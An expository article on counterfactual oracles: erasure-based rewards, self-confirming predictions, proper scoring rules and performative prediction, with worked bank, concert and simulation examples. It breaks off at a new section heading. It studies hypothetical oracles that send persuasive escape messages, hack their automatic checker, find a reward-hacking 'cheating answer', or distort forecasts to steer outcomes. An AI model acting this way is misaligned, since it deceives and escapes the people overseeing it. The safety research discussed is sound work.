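# Whether counterfactual oracles need a utility function or can rely on sequence prediction

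## Oracles, and predictions that change what they predict

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. When someone asks a *counterfactual oracle* about a future event, it predicts what would happen if nobody ever read its prediction. This is meant to leave the system with nothing to gain from influencing its readers. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke designed the first version in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their system can earn a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden. A simpler possibility came up two years later. The reward may be unnecessary, and a program that only predicts the next item in a series of observations might do the same job.

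### Why confine an AI to answering questions

According to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest the name "Oracle AI". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a machine far more intelligent than any human could steer the future towards whatever goals it had. Making sure in advance that those goals were good had proved harder than expected, so they considered a machine that affects the world only through its answers. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

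Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives reasons for preferring an oracle to an AI that acts on its own. The simplest is that an AI with access to a factory has many physical ways to escape, while an AI behind a text terminal can only use conversation. Another is that people with different values could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want to load their own values into an AI that acts on its own, and would each call the others' version unsafe, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Human values take a long time to describe, and the oracle's specification leaves most of them out. Using description length as a rough measure, Armstrong estimated that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe general AI.

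Oracles are also easier to check. Armstrong suggested asking questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and verifying a random sample of the answers. People have to choose the sample after the oracle replies, because an oracle that could identify the test questions might answer them differently.

None of this makes the box sufficient. Armstrong recounts five games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him, though the gatekeeper would receive $10 for refusing. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of them. Five informal games are weak evidence, but a persuader more capable than a human would presumably do better.

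Even if an oracle never tries to escape and can affect the world only through its answers, those answers can still change the world, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out. This undermines the agreement among Armstrong's factions, who all want accurate answers. When an answer alters the outcome it predicts, "accurate" could mean right about the world in which people have read the answer or right about the world in which they haven't.

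### A forecast that moves its own target

Banks are the standard example. A bank lends out much of what its depositors put in, so it cannot repay all of them on the same day. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) told a parable about a flourishing bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue for their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) likewise explains that a rumour of withdrawals exceeding what a bank can handle may be enough to start a run, which may cause the bank to fail. Economists argue over how often this happens to banks that were sound to begin with. Either way, an oracle's prediction about a bank could affect the outcome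 if depositors read it and react.

A prediction can also fail because people heard it, as when a forecast of a bank run prompts the central bank to step in with a loan. Merton discusses such predictions in a footnote on the "suicidal prophecy." In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) asks how likely the predictions of a forecaster trusted by the whole market are to fail in this way.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turned the bank run into a small mathematical model. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers see it and decide whether to withdraw, and as a result the actual probability becomes

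f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30%, the formula gives a true chance of about 25%, so the forecast was too gloomy. If it prints 75%, the true chance is about 77%. The printed and true chances match exactly at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each of these is a *self-confirming prediction*, or *fixed point*, meaning a prediction that is accurate once people have heard it and reacted. The same bank on the same morning therefore has a 90% chance of a run if the newspaper prints 90%, but a 10% chance if it prints 10%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so an editor who requires only accuracy could not object to either.

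### Grading the forecaster

Anyone who trains or pays a forecaster needs a way to grade its predictions against outcomes. A numerical grade is called a *loss* if lower numbers are better and a *score* if higher numbers are better. Squared error, a common loss, is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. If a bank run counts as 1 and no run as 0, a forecast of 30% has a loss of 0.09 when there is no run and 0.49 when there is one. Putting a minus sign in front of a loss turns it into a score.

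A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error with its minus sign qualifies. Suppose the true chance of a run is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. The expected loss is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when the forecaster reports *q* and positive otherwise. The second term measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on *p*. Reporting *q* therefore minimizes the expected loss. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30%, for example, expects to lose 0.21 by saying 30% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

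The proviso about not affecting the outcome carries a lot of weight, though. Once depositors read the forecast, *q* is no longer a fixed fact about the bank. It depends on *p*, and so the second term comes within the forecaster's reach. The formula from Oesterheld and colleagues gives these figures:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
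| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 0.177 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest and both have an expected loss of 0.09, so squared error doesn't favor the forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive over the one that probably leads to its failure. Forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected loss. That forecast is false, since the chance of a run it produces is 94.6%, but it frightens so many depositors that the outcome becomes easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, raises the general concern that an oracle judged on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable.

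### Rewards, utilities and plain predictors

Whether a particular system responds to that incentive depends on how it arrives at its answers, and several terms that sound alike need separating.

A *reward function* is the rule that assigns the number a system is trained or built to maximize. For example, the rule might give a chess program 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or score an oracle by its squared error. A *utility function* ranks outcomes by number, and an agent uses that ranking to choose what to do. An agent that assigns 1 to the bank surviving and 0 to the bank failing will make whichever announcement gives the bank the best chance of surviving. The designers build the reward function as part of the set-up, while the utility function, if there is one, is part of how the system itself makes choices.

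A *sequence predictor* takes a history of observations and gives probabilities for the next one. From a month of weather records, it might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. This definition specifies only inputs and outputs, not a preference for rain over sunshine or an estimate of how people will react to the forecast.

*Self-supervised learning*, the usual way of making such a predictor today, trains a system to predict hidden parts of data from the visible parts, without human labels. A language model, for example, learns by guessing the next word of an existing text from the words before it. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word, so the loss is larger when that probability is smaller: about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, this is the logarithmic scoring rule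 turned into a loss, and the logarithmic rule is proper, just as squared error is. Much the same arithmetic can therefore grade a language model and an oracle. But the text was finished before the language model predicted it, whereas the depositors have yet to decide when the oracle makes its prediction, so the outcome can still change.

### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether counterfactual oracles needed the whole utility-function approach, and whether a simple sequence predictor could replace it. Armstrong (2019) reported these questions on 3 May 2019 in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* and answered "no, and yes". The predictor has to forecast the next observation assuming *erasure*, a randomly chosen event in which the system's answer is hidden from everyone and only checked automatically against the outcome. Armstrong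 held that this assumption keeps the forecasts counterfactual, so the utility function can be dropped. Armstrong wrote "utility function/reward function", as though the two were the same thing, so the answer was meant to apply to both.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that counterfactual oracles are closely related to Christiano's counterfactual oversight. In Christiano's scheme, people label a random subset of cases and train the system on those, choosing the cases only after the system has handled them. As long as the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot tell a training case from a live one. This description uses the terms of ordinary supervised learning, in which a system fits its outputs to labelled examples, and in those terms talk of utility functions seems optional.

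The answer matters because the two kinds of system may treat the bank forecast differently. A system that chooses answers by their expected reward compares the consequences of printing 10% and 100%. If its reward depends on published forecasts, it has a reason to print 100% and start a run. A system that only reports probabilities may never make that comparison. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same distinction between two procedures. The first looks for the forecast that scores best once its effect on the outcome is taken into account, so it can favor steering the depositors. The second has no such incentive, because it fits the forecast to the outcome's probabilities as if they were fixed, then repeats the fit as the outcome shifts. If it converges, it reaches a self-confirming forecast, and which one it reaches depends on accidents such as where the fitting began.

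*Underspecification of Oracle AI* counts generative models, which include language models, as a type of oracle. If a sequence predictor is enough, developers of counterfactual oracles could start from the kind of training that already produces these models. They would not have to build a reward-seeking agent and then remove its incentive to influence its readers. A sequence predictor may not be enough, however, because a system trained only to predict could turn out to choose its answers in some other way.

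Removing the utility function is also only half of what Armstrong claimed. A sequence predictor with no interest in the bank's fate still isn't counterfactual if the newspaper prints its forecasts and they have to be right about the world in which people read them. Only self-confirming forecasts are then correct, and Armstrong remarks that nobody knows what those are without a very good understanding of how the world works. The counterfactual forecast is easier to interpret. It is the chance of a run on the bank on a day when the newspaper doesn't print the forecast, and that chance need not be 10%, 60% or 90%.

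## The original design: a reward paid only when the answer is hidden

Armstrong and O'Rourke started with a system that gives whichever answer brings it the most reward. They looked for a reward rule under which the system gains nothing by influencing its readers. Their rule relies on erasure, the random hiding of some answers.

### One question from start to finish

A user picks a quantity *F* that a machine will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle's answer, a number *o*, goes into a sealed store. A random device then determines whether the answer is erased, an event Armstrong and O'Rourke call *E*. The user sets the probability of erasure, perhaps at one in a hundred, but neither the user nor the oracle can predict the result of a particular draw.

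If erasure happens, the answer stays in the store until the quarter ends. An automatic checker then compares it with the actual profit and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. The user learns nothing from that round and is not allowed to ask again.

If the answer isn't erased, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down before the user reads the answer.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, call the two branches "reward mode" and "read mode". They analyze both with a diagram that has a node for each variable and an arrow for each causal effect. By their criterion, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to its reward. An ordinary question-answering system can influence the world through its answer, and it has a reason to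 do so because the world affects its reward. In read mode the reward is always zero, so the system has no such reason. In reward mode nobody sees the answer, so the system can't use it to influence the world.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design as two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, where nobody reads it. The erased rounds make this practical because they give the checker real outcomes from a world where nobody read the answer.

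### An answer that lets the oracle out

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a pessimistic model. They assumed that some answer, perhaps a very persuasive message, would lead anyone who read it to release the oracle. They also assumed that the oracle could find this answer and, once free, set its own reward to the maximum.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and an honest profit forecast scores 0.8 on average because profits are hard to predict. The escape message is a poor forecast, so it scores 0.1 if the checker grades it, but it brings a reward of 1 if someone reads it and frees the oracle. When people read every answer, the escape message is the better choice because it brings a reward of 1 instead of 0.8.

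If erasure happens once in a hundred rounds, the honest forecast earns 0.8 in that round and nothing in the others, an average of 0.008 per round. The escape message earns an average of 0.001. It may still persuade the people who read it in the other 99 rounds, but by then the oracle's reward is final.

This result depends on the shutdown. If the oracle were still running when the user read the message, it could escape in 99 rounds out of 100 and replace the zero with a 1. The message would then be worth about 0.99, far more than an honest answer. Giving no reward for answers that people read works only if the oracle cannot change the reward afterwards.

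This design removes the oracle's reason to send an escape message, but an accidental one would be just as dangerous, for example early in training, when the oracle's answers are close to random. A long, persuasive message is very unlikely to come up by chance, and the paper's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, reduces the danger further by restricting the oracle to a short list of permitted answers.

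### Why accuracy about the unread world pays best

The payment rule fits on one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o).

*I_E* is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S(F, o)* is the checker's score for the answer *o* when the outcome is *F*. Since rounds without erasure pay nothing, the expected reward is

𝔼[R] = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E],

where 𝔼 stands for an average over what might happen and the vertical bar means "given that".

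This step assumes *random erasure*. *P(E)* is fixed only because the draw does not depend on the answer. If some answers made erasure more likely, an oracle with positive scores could gain by choosing them, even if they were inaccurate. If the scores were negative, as with negative squared error, it could gain by making erasure less likely, because the reward without erasure is zero, which is higher than any negative score.

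For the score, Armstrong and O'Rourke use the family

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

Here *g* is a smooth function whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and *g′* is its slope. Let *m* be 𝔼[F | E], the average profit when erasure happens. *F* enters the formula only as a plain multiple of the slope, so averaging the score replaces *F* with *m*:

𝔼[S_g(F, o) | E] = g(o) + (m − o) g′(o).

This replacement works only if the answer is properly hidden. Then the profit given erasure cannot depend on *o*, so *m* is the same number whatever answer the oracle gives.

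The right-hand side is the height at *m* of the tangent to the graph of *g* at *o*. Because the graph curves upward, the tangent lies below it everywhere except at *o*. Its height at *m* is therefore less than *g(m)* unless *o* = *m*, when the two are equal. The best answer is therefore *m*, the expected profit given erasure, 𝔼[F | E].

If *g(x)* = *x*², the score is 2*oF* − *o*². When the expected profit given erasure is 6, answers of 5, 6 and 8 have expected scores of 35, 36 and 32. Multiplying by an erasure probability of one in a hundred gives expected rewards of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32. A smaller probability would shrink all three rewards in the same proportion, so 6 would still be the best answer.

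A perfect maximizer would give the same answer at any erasure probability above zero, so users could keep the probability low to lose fewer answers. A system that has to learn needs more erasures. With an erasure probability of one in a hundred, ten thousand questions yield only about a hundred answers to grade, and each can be graded only after its outcome is known.

The probability of erasure cannot be zero, because "given erasure" would then refer to something that never happens. This matters for newer proposals that ask the counterfactual question without a random draw. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites Armstrong and O'Rourke, suggests asking an AI how likely an event is if the AI's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. It warns that if the assumed situation is inconsistent with the AI's training data, the conditional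 probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. Real erasures avoid this by putting examples of the assumed situation into the data.

The erased rounds also define the counterfactual, which is that the user asked a question and got no reply. If depositors would panic at a blank space where the newspaper usually prints its forecast, a correct oracle has to predict that panic.

### Choosing and protecting the checker

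The family *S_g* is less arbitrary than it looks. Subtracting the score from *g(F)* gives a loss known as a Bregman function. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), citing Savage (1971), states that under weak conditions these are the only losses for which reporting the mean is always optimal. Someone graded on absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, does best to report the median instead.

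The choice between absolute and squared error can matter a lot when outcomes are lopsided. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset and compared a forecaster who knew the process and reported the true mean with a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the informed forecaster had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Designers who want their oracle to report expected profit therefore have to build a checker that rewards reporting the mean, such as one based on squared error.

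The derivation also assumes that nothing can manipulate the checker, because the formula describes the oracle's incentives only if the checker computes *S(F, o)*. An answer that exploited a bug in the checker's software could get the maximum score without being accurate, and nobody would notice because no person looks at answers in erased rounds.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai argued that a secure checker was feasible because it only has to measure a simple distance between a stored answer and an independently obtained outcome. Alex Turner objected in the discussion that the grade still comes from a physical system, and that making this system hard to hack runs into the same problems as keeping an AI in a box. Dai later added a note to the post reporting a change of mind. A checker that only does arithmetic is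 surely harder to manipulate than a human reader, but the proof needs one that is impossible to manipulate, which simplicity alone doesn't guarantee.

### One question at a time

The last assumption is *episodic reward*, meaning that the oracle maximizes its reward for the present question and gives no weight to later ones. Without this assumption, the oracle would again have an incentive to send the escape message. With the numbers used above, honest answers to a thousand questions would bring a total reward of about 8. An oracle that escaped in the first round and then gave itself a reward of 1 for every remaining question would get nearly 1,000.

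A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the design, raised the possibility that the oracle answers every question with the escape message. However often erasure happens, the user would eventually read one of these answers, and the oracle would get its maximal reward. Armstrong replied that an oracle maximizing an episodic reward does not optimize for the long term, and that the episode ends before the user reads anything. If the answer stays hidden, the episode instead continues until the outcome is known.

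The commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice", and said the strategy might protect people from some dangerous oracles but wouldn't hinder many others at all. Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its utility function, so in theory they can make that function episodic, and that they can also train the oracle episodically if it needs training.

This is a good reply for a system that actually maximizes *R*. Such an oracle needs no goodwill towards anyone, because an escape after its episode has ended adds nothing to *R*. The reply is weaker for a trained system. Designers write the reward, but training determines what the system pursues, and episodic training may not produce a system whose goal is limited to the current episode. Everitt and colleagues don't settle this either, because their diagrams describe a system making a single decision, with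 no later questions.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment in which an oracle predicts the profits of 26 companies. When the prediction is erased, company number *i* makes a base profit of 26 − *i*. When people read the prediction, their reaction changes the profit to 70% of the base profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a high forecast helps the company and a low one hurts it.

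The oracle was a very small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it trained only on erased rounds. Its error fell to zero on those rounds, but not on the rounds in which people read the prediction.

For a company with a base profit of 6, the trained network answers 6, which is exactly right if erasure happens. If people read the answer, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. Every correct counterfactual answer in this experiment is too low in the same way, because the profit after reading is always 1.3 times the base. More training on erased rounds would not reduce this error, because the network already predicts the profit under erasure correctly.

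Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that users want a different question answered. They know they will read the oracle's answer, so the premise that they never learn it is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig would rather ask what happens once someone has read the answer, and deal with the possibility that several answers may then be self-consistent.

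How much this matters depends on what the user does with the forecast. An investor looking for the most profitable of the 26 companies would still choose correctly, because reading the forecast raises every profit by the same 30%. An investor who needs the amount would get a forecast almost a quarter below the actual profit. In the experiment, anyone who knew the formula could correct for this by multiplying the forecast by 1.3, but users of a real oracle would rarely know how their reactions change the outcome.

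The experiment supports only part of the case for the design. It shows that a learner can find the counterfactual answer from erased rounds alone, even though its answers change the outcome in all the other rounds. It doesn't test the escape argument, because an answer in this setting can change a profit but cannot free the oracle or alter its reward.

### What each half of the formula does

In the reward *I_E* · *S(F, o)*, the score *S* measures accuracy and the factor *I_E* restricts the reward to erased rounds. The example of the company with a base profit of 6 shows what would happen if the designers kept the score, again 2*oF* − *o*², but also rewarded answers that people read.

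| Answer | Profit if hidden | Score if hidden | Profit if read | Score if read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 7.8 | 57.6 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 15.75 | 10.5 | 110.25 |
| 20 | 6 | −160 | 16.2 | 248 |

When the answer stays hidden, a forecast of 6 gets the highest score. If people read the answer, though, the score keeps rising with the forecast, so an oracle rewarded on those rounds would give the largest number it could. A forecast of 20 misses the resulting profit by 3.8 but still scores more than twice as much as the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, which matches the resulting profit exactly.

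Switching to negative squared error would make 10.5 the best answer in the read rounds. The two scores differ only by *F*², which makes no difference in erased rounds because the oracle cannot affect the profit there. In read rounds the oracle can affect the profit, so this term determines whether it has a reason to inflate it. With either score, the oracle gives the counterfactual answer of 6 if the designers reward it only in erased rounds, but not if they also reward it in read rounds.

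The restriction doesn't have to be part of a reward. In the company experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke imposed it by training the network only on the rounds in which nobody read the answer. When Armstrong returned to the design in 2019, he described the reward function as a way to train the oracle to give the right predictions. An ordinary prediction loss can also grade predictions for this purpose, provided that something else confines them to the case of erasure.

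## What happens when a predictor's answers are read and acted on

Suppose the designers of an oracle drop the reward, keep an ordinary prediction loss and don't use erasure. People read every forecast, and the system learns from whatever happens next. The designers haven't given it a utility function, but its forecasts can still shape the events they describe. How they do so depends on whether the system searches for the forecast with the best expected score or fits its forecasts to past results.

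### One concert, three forecasts

A venue asks an oracle for the probability that a concert will sell out. Fans who hear that a sell-out is likely hurry to buy tickets. If they read a forecast of *p*, the concert sells out with probability

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

If erasure hides the forecast, the probability is 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they are simple enough to work through by hand.

Take first a system that looks for the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, counting the forecast's own effect on ticket sales. The expected loss is *f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*², which simplifies to *f* − 2*fp* + *p*². Putting in the formula for *f* gives

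L(p) = 0.36 − 0.32p + 0.2p² = 0.2(p − 0.8)² + 0.232.

The squared term is zero at *p* = 0.8, so the system announces 80%. The concert then sells out with probability 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68, so the forecast is 12 percentage points too high. A system that has the formula can calculate this in advance. It still announces 80% because, as with the bank run, a false forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. The 80% forecast is the *score-maximizing report*, the answer with the best expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted.

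A system that fits past data behaves differently. Suppose the venue puts on many similar concerts and starts by publishing a forecast of 50%. Those concerts sell out 56% of the time, so the system changes its forecast to 56%. The next batch sells out 58.4% of the time, and the one after that 59.36%. Each forecast is 0.36 plus 0.4 times the previous one, so the forecasts approach the solution of *p* = 0.36 + 0.4*p*, which is 0.6. Each refit reduces the remaining distance to 0.6 by 60%. A forecast of 60% is self-confirming, so refitting no longer changes it.

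A counterfactual oracle answers 50%, since that is how often concerts sell out when nobody sees a forecast.

| Published forecast | System that gives it | Resulting chance of a sell-out | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Counterfactual oracle | 56% | 0.250 |
| 60% | Repeated refitting | 60% | 0.240 |
| 80% | Score maximizer | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | None of them | 76% | 0.240 |

The counterfactual answer has the highest loss of the four, so grading published forecasts would train the oracle not to give it, as it would with the company profits. The loss also doesn't distinguish an honest forecast of 60% from a false announcement that a sell-out is certain.

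### Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

Perhaps squared error is just the wrong rule. Oesterheld and colleagues investigated whether a different proper scoring rule would make the self-confirming forecast the best one. Calculus shows where squared error goes wrong. The slope of the expected loss is

L′(p) = 2(p − f) − f′(2p − 1),

where *f′* is the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast, 0.4 for the concert. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero (unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%), which means

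p − f = f′ · (p − ½).

The left side is the forecast's error. For the concert, the left side is 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. An honest forecast has no error, so it can be the best one only if readers don't react to small changes in it or if it is exactly 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the same difficulty arises beyond squared error. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one that only true beliefs maximize when the forecast has no influence) and any fixed point strictly between the extremes, some pattern of reactions makes that point the only self-confirming forecast but gives another forecast a better score. Their proof starts from a world in which the true chance always equals the forecast. With squared error, a forecast of 60% there has an expected loss of 0.24 and a forecast of 90% has 0.09, so the forecaster prefers 90%. If the chance is instead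 95% of the forecast plus 5% of 0.6, only 60% is self-confirming. But a forecast of 90% then produces a true chance of 88.5% and an expected loss of about 0.10, which is still much less than 0.24. Strict propriety guarantees that some better-scoring forecast like this always exists.

A second theorem shows that this is typical under fairly mild conditions. If we draw the readers' reactions at random from a sufficiently smooth family, then with probability one no forecast strictly between the extremes is both self-confirming and score-maximizing.

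Let *G(p)* be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports *p* when *p* is the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error of the score-maximizing report is at most the readers' sensitivity, *f′*, times the steepness of *G*, divided by its curvature. For squared error and two outcomes, this bound is *f′* times the forecast's distance from 50%, which is exactly the error of the concert forecast. The error can therefore be at most half the sensitivity, or 20 percentage points for the concert. The logarithmic rule, which is used to grade language models, limits the error to about 9 points. A concert forecaster that maximized the logarithmic score would announce about 73%, and the concert would sell out about 65% of the time.

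The researchers also generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five outcomes and found the best report for each under squared error, abandoning 52 cases that took too long to solve. The reported probabilities were on average 0.10 away from the ones that resulted and 0.15 away from the fixed point. We can learn little from these simplified, random cases about how depositors or concertgoers behave, but they do suggest that noticeable errors don't require carefully chosen examples.

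When there are two possible outcomes, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on the readers' sensitivity. The rule used in the proof grows exponentially with the forecast, so it rewards accuracy far more at some forecasts than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to offering a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They also proved that every rule achieving the same accuracy has this defect. When there are several fixed points, the forecaster still prefers the highest or the lowest. In the earlier bank example, it would have a reason to steer depositors to 10% or 90%, depending on the rule.

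With three outcomes this remedy fails, because no proper scoring rule can keep the error below a certain level for all reactions of a given sensitivity. When the influence is weak, that level is roughly proportional to it. So a venue that wants probabilities for "sold out", "half full" and "cancelled" can't rely on the choice of scoring rule to make a score maximizer report honestly.

### Training that ignores the answer's effect

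The refitted forecaster and the other system both used squared error, but the first reached 60% and the second 80%. Machine-learning researchers study this difference as *performative prediction*, which covers any prediction that influences its own target. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest loss when its influence is counted, and "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. For the concert, 80% is optimal and 60% is stable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-confirming ones.

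Ordinary training tends towards the stable forecast because of how it calculates corrections. After each concert, the record shows *y* = 1 for a sell-out or *y* = 0 for anything else. The loss is (*p* − *y*)², and its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *y*). This calculation treats *y* as a fixed number, which is reasonable, since the concert is over. Averaged over many concerts, the slope is

2(p − f).

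The full slope of the expected loss has a second term, −*f′*(2*p* − 1), which measures what the system could gain by changing the outcome. Ordinary training omits this term. At 60% the remaining term is zero, so the forecast does not change, though the omitted term would have raised it. At 80% the remaining term lowers the forecast, and the omitted term would have exactly cancelled that effect.

Programmers can leave out such a term deliberately with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat some quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust a model. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson use the idea to describe a class of oracles that optimize their predictions but not the effects of those predictions. A system trained on recorded outcomes doesn't need the instruction, because the calculation already treats those outcomes as constant.

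Other training methods bring the missing term back. Suppose the venue publishes 0%, 10%, 20% and so on for many concerts each, then keeps whichever forecast had the lowest average loss. Given enough concerts, it will settle on 80%. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning method that makes choices more likely when they bring higher scores, would also favor the score-maximizing report. So would a learned table of each forecast's expected score. This depends on whether training compares the results of publishing different forecasts or only compares forecasts against results already on record, not on whether the designers call their number a reward or a loss.

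The comparison can also enter when a developer chooses between learning algorithms. A developer might try several learning algorithms, let each publish forecasts for a year, and keep the one with the best total score. Even if every candidate fits past data in the ordinary way, this selection favors an algorithm whose forecasts make the outcomes easier to predict.

A system with a good model of the fans could also do this refitting internally, without waiting for months of concerts. It might start with 50%, work out that publishing 50% would lead to a 56% chance, revise its answer, and continue until the answer stopped changing. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between two parts of the oracle. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the current belief, and the other updates the belief in light of the forecast. The only equilibria are fixed points. But if the forecasting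 part moves first and anticipates the update, the game yields the score-maximizing report instead, so a system that knows how people will react could give either answer.

Two further procedures lead to fixed points or close to them. The first is *no-regret learning*, in which a system aims to do almost as well in the long run as the best alternative forecaster judged on the same events. If an oracle keeps announcing 80%, concerts sell out 68% of the time. A rival who privately forecast 68% would have an expected loss of 0.218, compared with the oracle's 0.232. The oracle therefore has a regret of about 0.014 per concert, which it can remove only by becoming accurate. If the rival *published* 68% instead, fewer fans would rush to buy tickets, the chance of selling out would fall to 63%, and the rival's loss would be 0.235, worse than the oracle's. Oesterheld and colleagues use the comparison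 with private forecasts and prove, under some technical conditions, that regret per round goes to zero exactly when the average prediction error does.

The other procedure is a simplified prediction market. Each trader submits one forecast, the market publishes the average, and a proper scoring rule grades each trader separately. Small traders can hardly move the average, so they have little reason to distort their forecasts. With the concert's numbers and squared error, a single trader would forecast 80%, two equal traders would each forecast 65%, and ten would each forecast 60.7%.

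### Four simulated oracles

Armstrong compared several of these procedures in a simulation. In each round, an oracle gives a number *x* between −5 and 5, and the outcome is a number *y* that depends on *x* and on chance. The loss is (*x* − *y*)². Two answers, −2 and 4, are self-confirming on average. When an answer is slightly off −2, the outcome tends to be off by more, so a learner that starts near −2 moves further away. Near 4, deviations shrink. Outcomes are also noisier at 4, with a standard deviation of 4 compared with 1 at −2. Armstrong added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss drops to zero, to represent an answer that achieves a low loss by hacking the set-up or tricking a person.

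The first oracle, which Armstrong called "deluded", starts with a random number and then gives the average of all the outcomes so far. It ignores its own influence on those outcomes. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, each lasting 10,000 rounds, it converged to 4. In the others it drifted down to −5, the lower limit of the permitted range, and stayed there. Without that limit it would have kept falling forever. Both results are poor by the oracle's own measure, and its loss was lower in the early rounds than after it had finished learning.

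The second oracle accounts for the effect of its answers on the outcome, but it can only choose among the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 rounds trying them all, then sticks with the one that had the lowest average loss. It settled on −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the other half. Both have an expected loss of 1. At −2, the forecast is right on average, and the loss comes from noise in the outcome. At −3, the outcome is always −4, so the forecast is always off by one.

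The third oracle uses the same method with 101 permitted answers, spaced 0.1 apart. One of them is 2.5, and once the oracle found it, it gave no other answer.

The fourth is a counterfactual oracle. Each round, its answer has a one-in-ten chance of being erased, in which case the world receives 0 instead. Like the deluded oracle, it averages outcomes, but only those from erased rounds. Its answer quickly converged to 1, the average outcome when the world receives 0.

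| Oracle | Final answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all outcomes | 4 (69.3% of runs) or −5 (30.7%) | 16 or 9 |
| Best of 11 answers | −2 (50.3%) or −3 (49.7%) | 1 |
| Best of 101 answers | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Averages erased rounds only | 1 | 0, apart from unavoidable noise |

Armstrong chose the world's response to bring out these behaviors, so the percentages don't apply outside the simulation. Comparing the first and last oracles is still informative, because they run the same simple algorithm on different data. Neither searches for high-scoring answers or has anything resembling a utility function. Averaging every round led to 4 or −5, and averaging only the erased rounds led to 1. The middle two oracles differ only in how many answers they can consider, and the one with more options found the cheating answer.

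Like the company forecasts, the fourth oracle's answer is too low once people read it. When it publishes 1, the outcome averages 2. Even in the erased rounds, people receive a 0, and the outcome might have been different if they had received nothing.

### How far a fixed point can lie from the unread world

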